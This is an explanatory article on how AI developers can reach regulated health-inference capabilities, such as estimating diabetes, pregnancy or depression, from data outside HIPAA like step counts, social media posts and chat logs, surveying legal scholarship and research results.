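# Regulatory arbitrage through training data: reaching regulated AI capabilities from less-regulated sources

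## What is regulatory arbitrage through training data?

Regulatory arbitrage through training data means training an AI system on data that a rule does not cover, to give it an ability that the rule would have governed if the developer had used the more obvious data. Two diabetes models show what this can look like.

A research team can train a model on years of a hospital's blood tests, diagnoses and prescriptions to estimate each patient's risk of diabetes when they first develop prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes). These estimates are useful to clinicians because about 98 million American adults have prediabetes, according to *Risk stratification at prediabetes onset and association with diabetes outcomes*, and their risk varies. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, a review of the field, lists one such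 model with a score of 0.816, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. In *Physical activities enable scalable foundation modelling for broad-spectrum health prediction*, Wu, Zhu and Xu (2026) present StepFM, which uses a week of step counts and no medical measurements. It scored 0.85 at distinguishing people with diabetes from people without it.

Both models estimate how likely a person is to have or develop diabetes. Their scores do not show that step counts work better than hospital records, because forecasting a disease is probably harder than detecting one that is already there. StepFM's score also fell to 0.76 on an older survey whose participants wore the sensor at the waist instead of the wrist.

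A US hospital that wants to train AI on identifiable patient records needs either a purpose permitted by the health privacy law, HIPAA, or each patient's written authorisation. It must also bind any outside contractor to written safeguards. A company that collects step counts through its own consumer app has none of these duties under HIPAA. Its main federal regulator is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices and has mostly used that power to hold companies to their own privacy policies.

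The two cases differ in data provenance, meaning where a piece of data came from, who collected it, and under what rules and permissions. Step counts here are proxy data, which is data that correlates with a fact closely enough to estimate it without recording it directly. The estimate is inferred data, a fact about a person that a model worked out and nobody collected from that person.

### How a model gets from steps to diabetes

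StepFM is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. It is much smaller than a language model, with 3.4 million adjustable parameters, but it follows the same approach. In pretraining, which needs no diagnoses, Wu and colleagues gave it 141 million minute-by-minute step readings and had it predict each hour's activity from the hours before, along with summary patterns such as how much a person sits.

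The next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specific dataset, here one that pairs step counts with known health conditions. Wu and colleagues used a light version, leaving the pretrained model unchanged and fitting a simple classifier on top for each of 21 conditions. This is the only step that uses anyone's health status, and 30 percent of the labelled examples gave nearly the same result as all of them. A developer therefore needs health facts about some people, but not about the people to whom it later applies the model, who may never have told anyone about their health.

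The scores above are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random person with a condition above a random person without it, so a model with an AUROC of 0.85 ranks 85 in 100 such pairs correctly. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model can score well on a rare condition, such as emphysema (about 1 percent of people in the StepFM data), and still flag many healthy people for every sick one.

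### Arbitrage, innovation and lawbreaking

Regulatory arbitrage means deliberately arranging an activity so that it falls under the lighter of two sets of rules. The term is familiar from finance, where a bank might move a loan into a separate company because that company can hold less capital against it. Nicolas Terry, a law professor at Indiana University, applied the idea to health data, most fully in *Regulatory Disruption and Arbitrage in Health-Care Data Protection* (2017).

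Terry starts from two neighboring regulatory domains, in the simplest case one with heavy rules and one with none. Friction between them can take the form of turbulence, which may pass or do little harm, or disruption, which is more lasting and serious. In the abstract of Terry's article, arbitrage occurs when a business "purposefully exploits disruption", basing its choices on the difference between the two domains. Terry counts data brokers, which collect and resell personal information, as an example of arbitrage. Health apps and wearables counted only as turbulence and disruption when Terry wrote, because their makers had ended up in an area for which nobody had written rules.

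This definition depends mainly on purpose, so a rough test for telling arbitrage from ordinary innovation is whether the firm would have made the same choice if both domains had the same rules. Wu and colleagues' stated reasons for using step counts would still hold under equal rules, since phones and pedometers record steps everywhere and the data take little computing to process. They also call step data "inherently privacy-preserving", which is questionable because their model estimates 21 health conditions from it. A company that built an identical model because its lawyers had warned it against using medical records would be engaged in arbitrage, though users would have no way to tell the two models apart.

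Lawbreaking is easier to distinguish from arbitrage, because someone engaging in arbitrage follows the rules of the domain they chose, however light. A hospital that gives a developer identifiable records without authorisation or a permitted purpose violates HIPAA. An app company that promises to keep step counts private and then sells them also breaks the law, in this case the FTC's ban on deception, even though it operates in the lightly regulated domain.

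*The Great Regulatory Dodge* (Nissenbaum, Strandburg and Viljoen, 2023) puts less weight on motive. It defines a dodge as the use of legal openings, together with technical means and corporate structures, to get around the spirit or letter of a sector-specific privacy law. In a scoping dodge, a company escapes a law although its activities resemble those the law covers, usually because the legislature listed types of organisation as a proxy for the activities it wanted to regulate. This can happen without anyone planning it, when technology moves the activity to a new type of organisation years after the law was drafted. In an exception dodge, a company covered by the law shifts its business into one of the law's exceptions, until much of what the law was meant to regulate is exempt.

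Terry's definition suits questions of blame. Nissenbaum and colleagues' definition is more useful for drafting a statute, because a gap in a rule is fairly easy to see, while a firm's reason for preferring one dataset to another is hard to prove.

### What a rule can attach to

Every rule applies only when some fact triggers it. For AI and health information, the main candidates are who holds the data, what kind of data it is, what a product claims to do, and what a model can do.

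HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, is the leading example of a rule that depends on who holds the data. Its privacy rule binds what the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) calls covered entities: health plans, the clearinghouses that convert billing data from one format to another, and health care providers that send information electronically for standard transactions such as insurance claims. It also binds their business associates, the contractors that handle identifiable health information on their behalf. Protected health information is identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care that one of these organisations holds or transmits. A company that sells only workers' compensation insurance is not a covered entity, even though it may hold detailed health information about injured people.

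The same fact can gain or lose HIPAA protection depending on who holds it. A glucose reading in a clinic's computer is protected health information. Once the patient types the same reading into an ordinary phone app, it is consumer health data there, the general name for health-related data held by companies outside HIPAA. According to JD Supra's *OCR Provides Guidance*, HHS has told the public that HIPAA in most cases does not protect information people download or enter into apps for personal use, wherever it came from. HIPAA does not cover search history or location either.

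According to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Health Apps and HIPAA*, a developer can offer both an app covered by HIPAA and a direct-to-consumer version with the same functions that is not subject to the law, provided the developer keeps the information in the two versions separate. The consumer version stays outside HIPAA even if a doctor recommends it to patients or a patient uploads a medical record to it from the hospital's portal.

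Fertility apps show how much health data HIPAA can leave uncovered. They record menstrual cycles, body temperature, pregnancy test results, mood and sex drive, and one of them, Glow, claims more than 25 million users. Nissenbaum and colleagues think the companies arguably meet HIPAA's definition of a health care provider. HIPAA still doesn't cover them because they generally do not send health information in connection with the listed transactions, which are mostly about billing. Congress was thinking of doctors and insurers when it passed HIPAA in 1996. HHS noted in *Examining Oversight of the Privacy & Security of Health Data* that fitness trackers did not exist then.

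A rule can attach to the kind of data instead. In 1994, two years before HIPAA, the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, recommended that confidentiality attach to identifiable data itself, "regardless of who holds the data". Terry opens the 2017 article by noting that Congress ignored this advice. Such a rule would still have covered the glucose reading in the phone app. Whether it would have covered the step counts depends on whether a legislature counts steps as health data, and if it does, it is hard to say why shopping, typing speed or bedtime should not count too.

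Rules about product claims depend on what the seller says. The US Food and Drug Administration does not regulate as medical devices low-risk products for healthy living, which it calls general wellness products. A seller who says a watch detects diabetes therefore faces very different rules from one who says the same watch encourages people to walk more, regardless of what the software could infer.

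Finally, a rule can apply to what a model can do, as shown by testing, regardless of what data it was trained on. A model that identifies people with diabetes is then subject to the rule whether it learned from blood tests or footsteps. This makes capability rules the natural response to arbitrage through training data. But someone has to define the capability, build a test for it, and run the test on every model that might have it, including models whose developers didn't intend them to have it.

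### How the idea developed

Legal scholars described this problem in health privacy well before anyone pretrained models on data such as step counts. Terry, in *Big Data Proxies and Health Privacy Exceptionalism* (2013), argued that large-scale data analysis lets companies build substitutes for medical records from data that medical privacy rules don't cover. Terry named three sources: "laundered" HIPAA data, which starts in the health system and leaves it lawfully; patient-curated data, which people collect and keep about themselves; and medically inflected data, which comes from outside the health system but suggests a medical condition. The "exceptionalism" in the title is the policy of protecting health information more strictly than other personal information. Terry predicted that proxies would end this policy by reducing protection to the low level that applies to most other data.

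The later work explains why US privacy law was so exposed. The law goes sector by sector, and most of it is what Terry calls downstream, meaning that it restrains someone who has already received the information, as a doctor's duty of confidentiality does. An upstream rule would limit collection in the first place. Only a person who obtained information in confidence can betray that confidence, and the maker of a pedometer app did not obtain it that way. Terry (2016) applied this to data brokers in *Big Data and Regulatory Arbitrage in Healthcare*, a chapter that Cambridge University Press published in 2018, and concluded that brokers had learned to do in the lightly regulated space what HIPAA forbids where it applies.

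In 2019 the law professor Nicholson Price and three co-authors called the resulting collections "shadow health records". These are collections of health data that third parties build outside the health system and that give a detailed picture of an individual's health. Price and his co-authors did not treat every such collection as an abuse. One of them, the bioethicist Kayte Spector-Bagdady, says in the University of Michigan's *More light needed on medical "shadow records" and "black box" tools* that industry can help innovation, but that relying on loopholes to collect health data without people's knowledge is "predatory".

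*Emergent Medical Data* (Marks, 2021) shifted attention from collecting health data to inferring it. Emergent medical data is health information that AI infers from trivial digital traces, as when a retailer works out from purchases which customers are pregnant, or a platform predicts from posts who might attempt suicide. On this account, a company need not hold anything that looks like a health record, shadow or otherwise, until it runs the model. Marks also found little evidence that such profiling works, and doubted that it does. That doubt weakens the case for calling it arbitrage, because a firm that cannot estimate the protected fact has not gained the regulated capability. Even so, an inaccurate model can harm the people it wrongly marks as suicidal.

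### Three routes to the same capability

These writers were mostly concerned with profiles of particular people. Training raises a further concern, because a model can apply what it learns from one group of people to everyone else, long after the developer has deleted the data. A developer who wants a regulated capability without the regulated data has three main routes.

One way to reach a regulated capability from less-regulated data is to use a proxy, such as step counts in place of blood tests. This works only as far as the two are correlated, and the developer still needs some labelled examples. People who try to keep dangerous knowledge out of general-purpose AI worry about the same kind of indirect learning. Some developers use data filtering, which removes material on a chosen subject, such as biological weapons, so that the model does not learn it. The model might still piece the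 subject together from related material that the filter let through.

Another method is to keep the data and change its legal status. HIPAA places no restrictions on de-identified health information. A hospital can de-identify its records by having a qualified statistician make a formal determination, or by removing a specified list of identifiers, provided it has no actual knowledge that what remains could identify anyone. A developer can then train a model on those records much as it could on step counts, and later use the model on identifiable people.

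The last route is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Suppose a hospital licenses out its diabetes model, and a buyer runs it on a million invented patients and trains a second model on the answers. The answers identify no one, so they fall outside HIPAA's definition of protected health information, yet the second model may pick up much of what the first learned from real patients. If the licence forbids this, the buyer is in breach of contract. Otherwise, the buyer can obtain a model derived from hospital records without ever handling those records.

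## How can a model learn a protected fact from data that never states it?

People with diabetes use slightly different words on Facebook, on average, than people without it, even though they rarely mention the diagnosis there. In *Evaluating the predictability of medical conditions from social media posts*, Merchant, Asch and colleagues (2019) measured how well a model can predict diagnoses from such differences. They recruited 999 patients at an urban US health system who agreed to share their medical records and up to five years of Facebook posts. The resulting data included 20 million words and 21 categories of diagnosis.

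The approach depends on the proxy correlating with the protected fact. In a study by Merchant and colleagues, the quarter of patients who most often used words such as "god", "family" and "pray" were 15 times as likely to have a diabetes diagnosis as the quarter who used them least. Only 49 patients had diabetes, so the true multiple could be as low as three, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold for other patients.

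With so many words and so few patients, some words would match a disease by luck, so the next step is to compress the data. An algorithm grouped words that tend to appear together into 200 topics, without using anyone's diagnosis. Merchant and colleagues added the 500 words and word pairs that best tracked the diagnoses, so each patient's data became a list of 700 numbers. Such a list is called a representation.

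Labels then connect the representation to the disease. A label is the true answer for one person, here a diagnosis in a medical record. Merchant and colleagues fitted a classifier to nine tenths of the patients, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing. The classifier's AUROC was 0.74 for diabetes and, among women, 0.79 for pregnancy.

An earlier and more famous study by Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) followed the same steps with Facebook likes. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes how they reduced a table of 55,000 likes to 100 components and predicted traits from those. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, they studied more than 58,000 users and predicted sexuality, ethnicity or political attitudes correctly in over 80 percent of cases.

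Pretraining, as used for the step-count model StepFM, is a more powerful form of compression. Illness changes how people move and what they write about, so numbers that help a model predict a person's activity, or the next word in a text, tend to contain some information about illness too. Unlabelled data is plentiful, so the model can learn its representation from millions of examples, even when the labelled sample is small.

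### How weak signals add up

*Emergent Medical Data* describes how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers partly from their purchases of unscented lotion, mineral supplements and cotton balls. Each purchase is weak evidence of pregnancy on its own. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives their combined weight.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of a shop's customers are pregnant, so the odds for any one customer are 1 to 9. Suppose also that pregnant customers are 3 times as likely as others to buy the lotion, 2.5 times as likely to buy the supplements, and twice as likely to buy the cotton balls. These multiples are likelihood ratios (LR): the probability of a signal among people with the trait, divided by its probability among people without it. In odds form, Bayes' rule is a multiplication:

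posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ = 1/9 × 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 1/9 × 15 = 15/9

Odds of 15 to 9 are 15 chances in 24, so a customer who buys all three products has a 62.5 percent probability of being pregnant. The lotion alone would raise the probability from 10 to only 25 percent.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent within each group, meaning that among pregnant customers, and separately among the rest, buying one product doesn't change the chance of buying another. Overlapping signals usually provide less evidence. If everyone who buys the lotion also buys cotton balls, perhaps because the shop shelves them together, the cotton balls add nothing once the shop knows about the lotion. The combined ratio then drops from 15 to 7.5, and the probability is about 45 percent. A model trained on labelled examples can learn about such overlaps, but it can't get new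 evidence from a redundant signal.

The starting odds matter just as much. If only one customer in a thousand had the trait, the same three independent signals would raise the probability to about 1.5 percent.

### Why deleting the sensitive field leaves the information

A developer might hope to protect a sensitive attribute, such as a diagnosis or a person's race, by deleting the column that records it. Information theory gives a way to say how much this achieves. Call the attribute A and everything else in the record X. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A, and it is zero only if the two are statistically independent. The total uncertainty about the attribute, H(A), splits into two parts:

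H(A) = I(A; X) + H(A | X)

Deleting the column for a protected attribute A removes only H(A | X), the information about A that can't be predicted from the rest of the record, X. The remaining information, I(A; X), stays in the proxies, so deletion accomplishes less when the proxies are better.

A model then turns X into some output Z, such as a representation or a risk score. If the model has no other access to this person's attribute, the data-processing inequality applies:

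I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

In words, processing can lose information about the attribute but cannot add any. Even a very large model can't find more about diabetes in someone's step counts than the step counts contain. Training on other people's data doesn't raise this limit, because it improves the model's predictions from X without changing X itself. The inequality also doesn't show that deleting the column removed the information, because a processing step can destroy information but isn't guaranteed to.

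Models can predict a patient's race from medical images, and the obvious proxies do not fully explain how. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell race from a scan. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models on scans labelled with patients' self-reported race and reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body build with only 0.65. The models could still predict race from damaged images, with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. In most cases, one ninth of an image worked almost as well as the whole.

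*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that models predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, but their predictions of race were less accurate and carried over poorly from one institution to another. The researchers concluded that the models were relying on confounders, which are other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups in the data. Confounders still reveal race when a hospital wants to hide it, but they are a poor way for a company to infer race, because the pattern may not hold at another hospital.

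### Someone must still supply the true answers

Marks argues in *Emergent Medical Data* that the Facebook study could not have been so accurate without medical records to train on. Facebook's own system for predicting suicide was trained without such records. Users report worrying posts, a human moderator decides whether to send help, and the posts that led to an intervention become the training examples. The model therefore learns what alarms friends and moderators, which overlaps with suicide risk but isn't the same thing. Researchers at Vanderbilt University trained a model on 5,167 medical records, and it predicted suicide attempts with an AUROC of 0.82 a week ahead and 0.75 about two years ahead. Facebook discussed obtaining patient records from university hospitals in 2018, but dropped the idea after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had exploited Facebook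 users' data.

The proxy route rarely avoids regulated or consented data entirely, but true diagnoses for a few hundred or a few thousand people can be enough. A developer can recruit those people as volunteers or reach them through a lawful arrangement with a hospital.

Language models loosen this requirement for traits that people often mention. Many people in the training text give their age, job or town alongside everything else they write, so the text in effect already contains many of the labels. Illness is harder to infer this way. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* reviewed 18 studies of diagnosis from records, diaries, social media posts and similar text, and most of them found that fine-tuning was crucial to better performance. In one, GPT-4 was the best model without fine-tuning but did not beat a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning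 requires a separate model and a very large sample for each condition, so *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* presents off-the-shelf language models as an alternative. Even a developer who uses one needs some true diagnoses to check the model's guesses.

### What language models infer from posts, chats and adverts

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and, without training the models further, asked them to infer eight traits of each user, including location, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right 85 percent of the time, and one of its first three was right 95 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. In one example, it placed a commuter in Melbourne because the comment mentioned waiting for a "hook turn", a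 traffic manoeuvre particular to that city.

Staab and colleagues used their own readings of the profiles as the correct answers in this experiment, keeping only the labels of which they were at least quite certain. The 85 percent therefore measures agreement with careful human readers, on traits that a human could infer. They also tested anonymisation, using a commercial tool to remove places, names, dates, ages and organisations from the comments. GPT-4 still identified the location 55 percent of the time, down from 86 percent. Accuracy fell by 41 points on the examples that human readers had found easiest, where users mostly stated the fact outright, and by only 8 points on the hardest.

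Newer studies check the guesses against what people report about themselves. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) studied 208 Reddit users who had given their age and sex in profile tags, and filtered out comments that disclosed either directly. With their method, GPT-4o was right 85 percent of the time. On the 143 users whose histories every method could process, a plain prompt was right 95 percent of the time, against 85 percent for their method. They also traced each guess to the comments behind it, typically about 3 percent of a user's total. Removing those comments lowered the success rate substantially more than removing the same number at random, so editing can help a user who knows which comments to edit.

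Chat logs leak personal information in a similar way. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan and removed the messages in which people described themselves. An open model, Llama-3.3-70B, then guessed country with an F1 score of 0.86, gender with 0.76 and age bracket with 0.51. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The first 5 percent of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender.

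A model can sometimes infer protected facts about people from the adverts they are shown, even if they write nothing themselves. *When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash using only the adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians, who had installed a browser plug-in and filled in a questionnaire. The model got gender right for 76 percent of them and party preference right for 42 percent. Guessing party preference in proportion to national figures would score 20 percent, but that is a weak benchmark because the volunteers' politics were unlike the country's. Always guessing the most common national preference was right for only 3 percent of them. Income predictions were close to chance, at 9 percent across twelve brackets. The adverts date from 2021 to 2023, and Facebook's owner, Meta, did not stop letting advertisers target people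 by political belief, health causes, religion or sexual orientation until 2022.

Personality has proved much harder to infer. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, interviewed 555 American adults about recent events in their lives and had them complete a short personality questionnaire in the same session. Three language models read the transcripts and estimated the questionnaire answers, and no correlation with the real answers exceeded 0.27. The models gave nearly the same estimates each time they were run, so a user could easily believe the estimates were accurate.

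Most of these models are well behind the strongest now in use. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) found that larger models generally infer traits more accurately than smaller ones in the same family, though the pattern doesn't hold between families. Current models probably do better on text with plenty of clues, but they may do no better at inferring income from adverts if the adverts contain almost nothing about income. There is also little research on this kind of indirect inference, which made up only 5.8 percent of the published work on privacy and language models that *Position* (2025) surveyed.

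### Consent and the people who never gave it

*Emergent Medical Data* distinguishes the training population, whose data is used to train the model, from the deployment population, on whom the model is later used. The 999 Facebook patients agreed to take part, but anyone whose posts the finished model later processed would not have agreed and might not know the model existed. The two populations' data can also be of different types. *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* describes a model that was trained on Facebook likes and then predicted people's religion and political views from their search queries.

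This undermines individual consent in two ways. Volunteers consent to the use of their own records, but most of the consequences fall on strangers. Someone who refuses to volunteer gains little protection, because the model can learn the same correlation from others. StepFM needed only a fraction of its labelled examples, so most of the labelled participants could have withdrawn without much effect on what it infers from everyone else's steps. To keep a condition private, a person would have to avoid leaving any data that correlates with it, and few people know which data does.

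Predictions are also less accurate for non-participants who differ from the volunteers. The Facebook patients were 76 percent female and 71 percent Black, and a link between religious language and diabetes in that group may not exist in another. In the chat logs, Zaman and Garimella found that the model's errors followed stereotypes. It took technical content as a sign that a user was male and fluent English as a sign that a user was American, so it classed half the women as men and got the country wrong for about half the Pakistani users. It also did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. The people it misclassified are harmed by a false profile, and they have no more say over their profiles than people who are profiled accurately.

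### Is there evidence that health profiling works?

In *Emergent Medical Data*, Marks objects that health profiling lacks evidence, but the objection is mainly to systems already in use, such as Facebook's suicide predictions and the software that scans American pupils' schoolwork for signs of self-harm. These systems rely on poor stand-ins for medical labels, and no one has independently tested their accuracy or safety. Google Flu Trends, which began in 2008 as an attempt to track influenza from search queries, failed and Google shut it down. But Marks accepts the Facebook study that used medical records and calls its predictive power impressive.

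In newer studies, models infer traits such as sex, age and location well from ordinary text, and in several of these studies the people themselves supplied the true answers. The evidence on illness is more mixed. Facebook posts predicted diabetes better than body-mass index did (0.74 against 0.64), though that result comes from a small number of patients. The scores for depression (0.64) and psychoses (0.58) were not far above guessing. In *Evaluation of large language models on mental health*, which tested 15 language models on social media posts, accuracy ranged from 45 to 77 percent for depression and from 50 to 70 percent for suicidal thoughts.

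Much stronger results exist, but they come from text that nearly states the fact. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* cites a fine-tuned model whose depression scores, based on text in which people described their symptoms, correlated at 0.83 with those people's own reports.

How accurate a prediction needs to be depends on what someone does with it. Suppose one user in a thousand is about to attempt suicide, and a platform's signals multiply the odds by 15, as the purchases did in the pregnancy example. The platform would flag about 67 people wrongly for each one it flagged correctly. If it sends police to their homes, as Facebook has done, every mistake puts somebody at risk. Marks describes several people whom American police shot dead after relatives had called for help with a mental health crisis. An advertiser with the same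 odds wastes about 67 adverts for each one that reaches the right person and may still make a profit, so weak evidence of accuracy won't necessarily discourage commercial profiling.

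## How much can fitness data reveal about a person's health?

Fitness trackers should reveal more about illness than Facebook posts do, because they measure the body. People with heart failure tend to walk less, and an infection usually raises the resting heart rate. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found signs of dozens of conditions in data ranging from step counts to minute-by-minute readings from five kinds of sensor. Their results differ on how much this data reveals beyond what could be predicted from a person's age, sex and weight.

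### What step counts can do on their own

StepFM, the step-count model, uses less information than any of the others. Wu and colleagues trained it on NHANES, a US government health survey in which about 14,000 people wore a wrist sensor for a week between 2011 and 2014. Most of the labels for the 21 conditions came from the same people's answers to health questionnaires. StepFM's mean AUROC across the 21 conditions was 0.73, and it outperformed the five other pretrained models compared on every condition except angina.

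Scores varied widely around the mean. StepFM scored 0.85 for diabetes and 0.83 for both heart failure and stroke, but only 0.66 for depression and 0.65 for thyroid problems. A model using Facebook posts scored about the same for depression. The other models did well and poorly on much the same conditions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on how closely a condition tracks physical activity than on the choice of model.

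Logistic regression, a much simpler method that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, performed nearly as well as StepFM, with a mean AUROC of 0.71. It used 99 features that people had designed by hand, such as daily step totals and how regular a person's days are. Most of StepFM's ability therefore comes from the step counts, and a developer without a foundation model could achieve most of its performance. StepFM also didn't need a full week of data, reaching a mean AUROC of 0.69 from a single day. The researchers nevertheless regard steps as a privacy-preserving kind of data, partly because raw motion signals record behaviour in finer detail.

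StepFM's results on other groups are less consistent. Its mean score across the 19 conditions the two surveys share fell to 0.68 on the older survey, which used waist sensors. It scored 0.89 at identifying disability among 44 Swiss people with multiple sclerosis. Among 72 people in Britain, it scored 0.79 for anxiety but 0.48 for cognitive impairment, slightly worse than guessing. In groups this small, a few people can change the score a lot.

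### How much of this is age?

StepFM performs best on diseases of later life, and older people also walk less. A model that had only learned to estimate age from steps would therefore appear to detect disease.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a group of 1,000 people are over 50 and half are under. Diabetes affects 80 of the older half and 20 of the younger. A model whose only input is whether someone is over 50 is tested on pairs of one person with diabetes and one without. It ranks a pair correctly if the person with diabetes is over 50 and the other is under 50, which is true of about 43 percent of pairs. In another 48 percent, both people are in the same age group, and AUROC counts half of these ties as correct. The model therefore scores 0.43 + 0.24 = 0.67 without detecting any sign of diabetes other than age. Finer age bands would probably raise the score.

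Wu and colleagues did not compare StepFM with a model that used only age, so their results can't show how much of the 0.85 for diabetes comes from age. The sample may also include children, since NHANES surveys them and the researchers mention no age limit. Telling a ten-year-old from a sixty-year-old is easy and helps a great deal in predicting diabetes.

In *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025), Erturk, Kamran and colleagues at Apple trained a model on 27 measurements from the Apple Watch and iPhone, including steps, heart rate, walking speed and body mass. The data covered 2.5 billion hours from 162,000 people. During pretraining, the model learned to give similar representations to pairs of weeks from the same person. This rewards it for picking up traits that stay constant in one person and differ between people, such as age and sex.

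The model estimated age to within 3.7 years on average and scored 0.999 on sex. Both results are partly circular, because Apple's software uses the wearer's age and sex to calculate some of the 27 measurements. On diabetes, which the Apple team tracked through blood tests, the model scored 0.77, well below StepFM's 0.85, although Apple had far more participants and richer data. All of Apple's participants were adults, which may explain part of the gap, though the two tests of diabetes also differ.

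Erturk and colleagues compared their foundation model with a simple baseline on 47 diseases and medications. The baseline used age, sex, body-mass index (BMI) and basic averages of the 27 measurements. The foundation model did better on 39 of the 47, with a median gain in AUROC of 0.017, and slightly worse on the other eight. A gain of 0.017 means the model correctly ranks 17 more pairs of people in every 1,000.

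*OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models that had only sensor data with a baseline that again had age, sex, BMI and simple averages. None of the seven beat the baseline at predicting 12 medical conditions and risks, though the closest were within the margin of error. They did much better at predicting age and sex, where the best model cut the baseline's error by 47 percent. The OpenMHC dataset is public and comes from My Heart Counts, a phone-based heart study that Stanford University has run since 2015. It covers 11,894 people and 67 million hours of recordings, with 32 health and lifestyle outcomes to predict.

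This is weaker evidence against Apple's model than it looks. Stanford's team had to rebuild the model from its published description and trained it on roughly 2 to 3 percent as many hours of data. Many participants had not worn a watch long enough for the model to work, so the researchers substituted the baseline's answer for 63 percent of predictions. Only the baseline used participants' ages. The near-tie suggests that a company that collects sensor data without asking customers their age or weight can do about as well as one that asks.

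Google's results suggest that scale helps. In *SensorFM*, Liu and McDuff (2026) describe a model that Google pretrained on more than a trillion minutes of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. They tested it on 35 outcomes in three separate studies with 13,985 participants, and it beat a model with hand-designed features on 34. Giving SensorFM people's age and sex helped less and less as the model grew, which Liu and McDuff take as a sign that larger models infer such traits from the sensor data. The largest version scored on average 9 percent higher on yes-or-no outcomes than the smallest, and the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. Scale especially helped in predicting anxiety and depression. StepFM's main test and the Facebook study gave weak results for depression.

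Fitness data also contains some information that medical records lack. *Beyond the Clinic* found that adding Fitbit data to medical records improved prediction for all ten outcomes it tested, using data from All of Us, a large US research programme. The average AUROC gain was 12.6 percent for diabetes and 6.8 percent for major depression. These gains do not show whether fitness data can replace the records, and a hospital that already holds the records is best placed to benefit from them.

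A high score that mostly reflects age is still useful to a company that doesn't know its customers' ages, but it exposes less than it seems to. An insurer or advertiser usually knows a person's age already, so it learns little from finding out that a 70-year-old has the typical risk of heart disease for that age.

### Pregnancy, infection and sleep

Age can't explain changes from one month to the next. Erturk and colleagues tested their model on eight such outcomes, and here it beat the baseline on every one:

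| Outcome | Baseline with age, sex, BMI and averages | Apple's behaviour model | Behaviour model plus pulse-sensor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy (AUROC) | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Respiratory infection (AUROC) | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Injury (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Sleep duration (share of variation explained) | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last column adds a separate Apple model that reads the raw signal from the watch's light-based pulse sensor. The two together did best on pregnancy, which changes both the heart and the way a person walks.

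These results raise a more serious privacy concern than the diabetes scores. An employer can roughly estimate an employee's diabetes risk by looking at them, but usually can't tell that someone is in the early months of pregnancy. Data from a watch worn every day can also be compared with the same person's earlier weeks, unlike data from a single survey or hospital visit.

New predictions of this kind are becoming easier to build. Google had language-model agents write and test programs that turn SensorFM's representation into predictions of particular outcomes. After more than 30,000 attempts, the agents' programs beat a simple classifier on 16 of 20 yes-or-no outcomes, and more capable language models wrote better programs. A developer with a good representation and some labels may soon need little specialist labour to predict each new condition.

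### What the watch adds to a blood test

WEAR-ME, a Google study of insulin resistance, tested the effect of adding watch data to ordinary medical tests. Insulin resistance is a condition in which the body's cells respond poorly to the hormone that controls blood sugar. It precedes about 70 percent of type 2 diabetes cases, and people can often reverse it with diet and exercise. Doctors seldom look for it because the tests that detect it are not part of a routine check-up.

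In *Insulin resistance prediction from wearables and routine blood biomarkers*, Metwally and Heydari (2025) describe a Google study of 1,165 volunteers across the US who wore a Fitbit or Pixel Watch and had blood drawn at Quest Diagnostics, a laboratory company. The researchers treated a standard score, HOMA-IR, as the correct measure of insulin resistance. It multiplies fasting insulin by fasting glucose and divides by a constant, and they counted anyone at 2.9 or above as insulin resistant.

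The model's accuracy depended heavily on what they gave it:

| Data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Watch data and demographics | 0.70 |
| Watch data, demographics and fasting glucose | 0.78 |
| Watch data, demographics and routine blood panels | 0.80 |

Fasting glucose was bound to help, since it is one of the two numbers in the formula used to define insulin resistance. The full model correctly identified 76 percent of the people who were insulin resistant (its sensitivity) and 84 percent of those who were not (its specificity). In a separate group of 72 people, sensitivity was 84 percent and specificity was 81 percent.

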